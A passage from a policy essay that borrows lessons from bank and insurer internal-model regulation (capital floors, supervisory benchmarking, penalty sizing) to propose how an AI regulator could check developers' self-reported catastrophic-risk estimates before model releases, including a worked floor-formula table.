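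Another test compares the model's daily profits and losses with the trading desk's. A desk that failed would automatically have to use the standard rules. The PRA now wants to run this test for three years before making it binding, because firms doubt it reliably separates good models from bad ones. If a supervisor with daily data can't yet set a pass mark, an AI regulator shouldn't expect to set one quickly.

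### What a single formula gets wrong

Abolishing internal models would create other errors. The standard formula's premium-risk figure for credit insurance is half the median model's, so moving credit insurers to the formula could leave them badly short of capital. Insurance Europe's *Internal models: a reinsurance perspective* argues that internal models analyse a firm's risks in more detail and give supervisors more to discuss with the firm. The industry benefits from the lower capital requirements that models often produce, but the credit insurance figures support the paper's argument.

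A common formula also leads every firm that uses it to make the same errors. At the end of 2022, the standard formula still didn't fully capture the risk of falling interest rates, while all the internal models in EIOPA's study included it. If every insurer had used the formula, a fall in rates could have left all of them short of capital at once. Firms also learn which investments a formula requires too little capital for, and buy more of them. The standard formula, for instance, requires no capital for the risk that an EU government's own-currency bonds lose value because investors doubt it will repay.

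EIOPA also argues that a variety of models discourages firms from all behaving alike, but the variety can be smaller than it looks. None of the 20 insurers explicitly modelled the physical risks of climate change to their property investments, so their 20 approved models offered no more protection against that risk than a single formula would have.

### The incentive for AI developers

A bank that understates its risk can hold somewhat less capital, but an AI developer just above a fixed limit has more to gain, because lowering its estimate from 1.02 to 0.98 percentage points could turn a prohibited release into a permitted one. Koessler and colleagues warned about this incentive, and the bank studies suggest it is a problem in practice. Banks understated defaults even though the true rate would become known within a few years, whereas a developer's estimate of a rare attack might never be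 checked against outcomes.

Plosser and Santos cite a principle from research on self-reporting, that the expected punishment must exceed what a firm loses by reporting honestly. Suppose an understated estimate lets a developer release a model a month early, which is worth $500 million, and the regulator detects one in ten such understatements. The penalty would then have to exceed $5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough only for a company with a turnover above $167 billion. A regulator could also raise the chance of detection, partly by comparing developers.

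### Giving developers identical scenarios

EU law requires banking supervisors to compare banks' models every year. The 2024 exercise on market risk used hypothetical portfolios at 43 banks, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports* (2025). An AI regulator could run a similar exercise by describing a particular kind of attack and an imaginary AI model, including its test results, its safeguards and who can use it. Each developer would apply its approved method and report a full probability distribution and its figure for each step of the attack.

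Suppose five developers each estimate the risk in four scenarios. If they were equally cautious and their rankings varied randomly and independently between scenarios, the chance that one of them would give the lowest estimate in all four is 5 × (1/5)⁴, or 0.8%. A regulator who saw this would have good reason to examine that developer's method, and could use the figures for each step to decide where to look, for instance at the assumed success rate of a filter.

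Such a result wouldn't prove bad faith, because a developer with an optimistic panel of experts would also come lowest every time. Two further comparisons, borrowed from the bank studies, could help:

- The regulator could include a disguised description of the developer's own AI model. If the developer rates that description as riskier than the same model in its official file, optimistic experts can't be the whole explanation.
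- The regulator could check whether a developer's estimates fall, relative to the others', when it has a release close to the limit. Plosser and Santos found the equivalent pattern in banks that were short of capital.

A developer might recognise its own model from the test results, so the regulator would have to alter details that don't affect the risk. Comparisons can also make estimates worse. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start to report what they expect other banks to report. Developers should therefore submit their answers before seeing anyone else's, and the regulator should change the scenarios each year. Comparisons would still miss errors that all the developers share.

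### A floor in the running example

A floor for AI needs a reference estimate that the developer doesn't control. The regulator could publish one for each level of capability, based on its own panel of experts, and adjust it for who can use the model. The developer would then have to compare the larger of two figures with the limit:

max(own estimate, k × reference estimate)

Suppose the reference figure for a hosted model that does help novices is the original example's average rise of 2.08 percentage points, based on 20 attempts a year. The developer estimates a rise of 0.86 points, and the limit is one point.

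| Attempts with access | k | Reference estimate | Floor | Developer's own estimate | Figure that counts | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 72.5% | 2.08 | 1.51 | 0.86 | 1.51 | No |
| 20 | 50% | 2.08 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 1.04 | No |
| 20 | 40% | 2.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 9 | 72.5% | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.70 | Yes |

With k at 72.5%, the developer can't get its release approved by finding more optimistic experts, because even an estimate of zero would count as 1.51 points. It has to make a change that also lowers the reference estimate. Vetting that keeps out 11 of the 20 attackers would be more than enough, because the floor stays within the limit as long as no more than 13 have access.

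The floor disadvantages developers whose models are safer than the reference assumes. Once a company's risk estimate was below the floor, it would get no credit for an excellent new filter and would have less reason to build the next one. The regulator could reduce this problem by lowering k for safeguards that independent testers have tried to break. It could also adapt the market-risk data test and let developers use their own figures only for inputs with enough evidence behind them. Those inputs might include the effectiveness of a filter tested against thousands of requests, but would not include the number of people planning an attack.

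Banks' standard rules assign a risk weight to almost every loan, but the regulator's reference estimate for AI would be a judgement about rare events and could be far too low. The regulator should therefore never accept an estimate merely because it is above the floor based on that reference.
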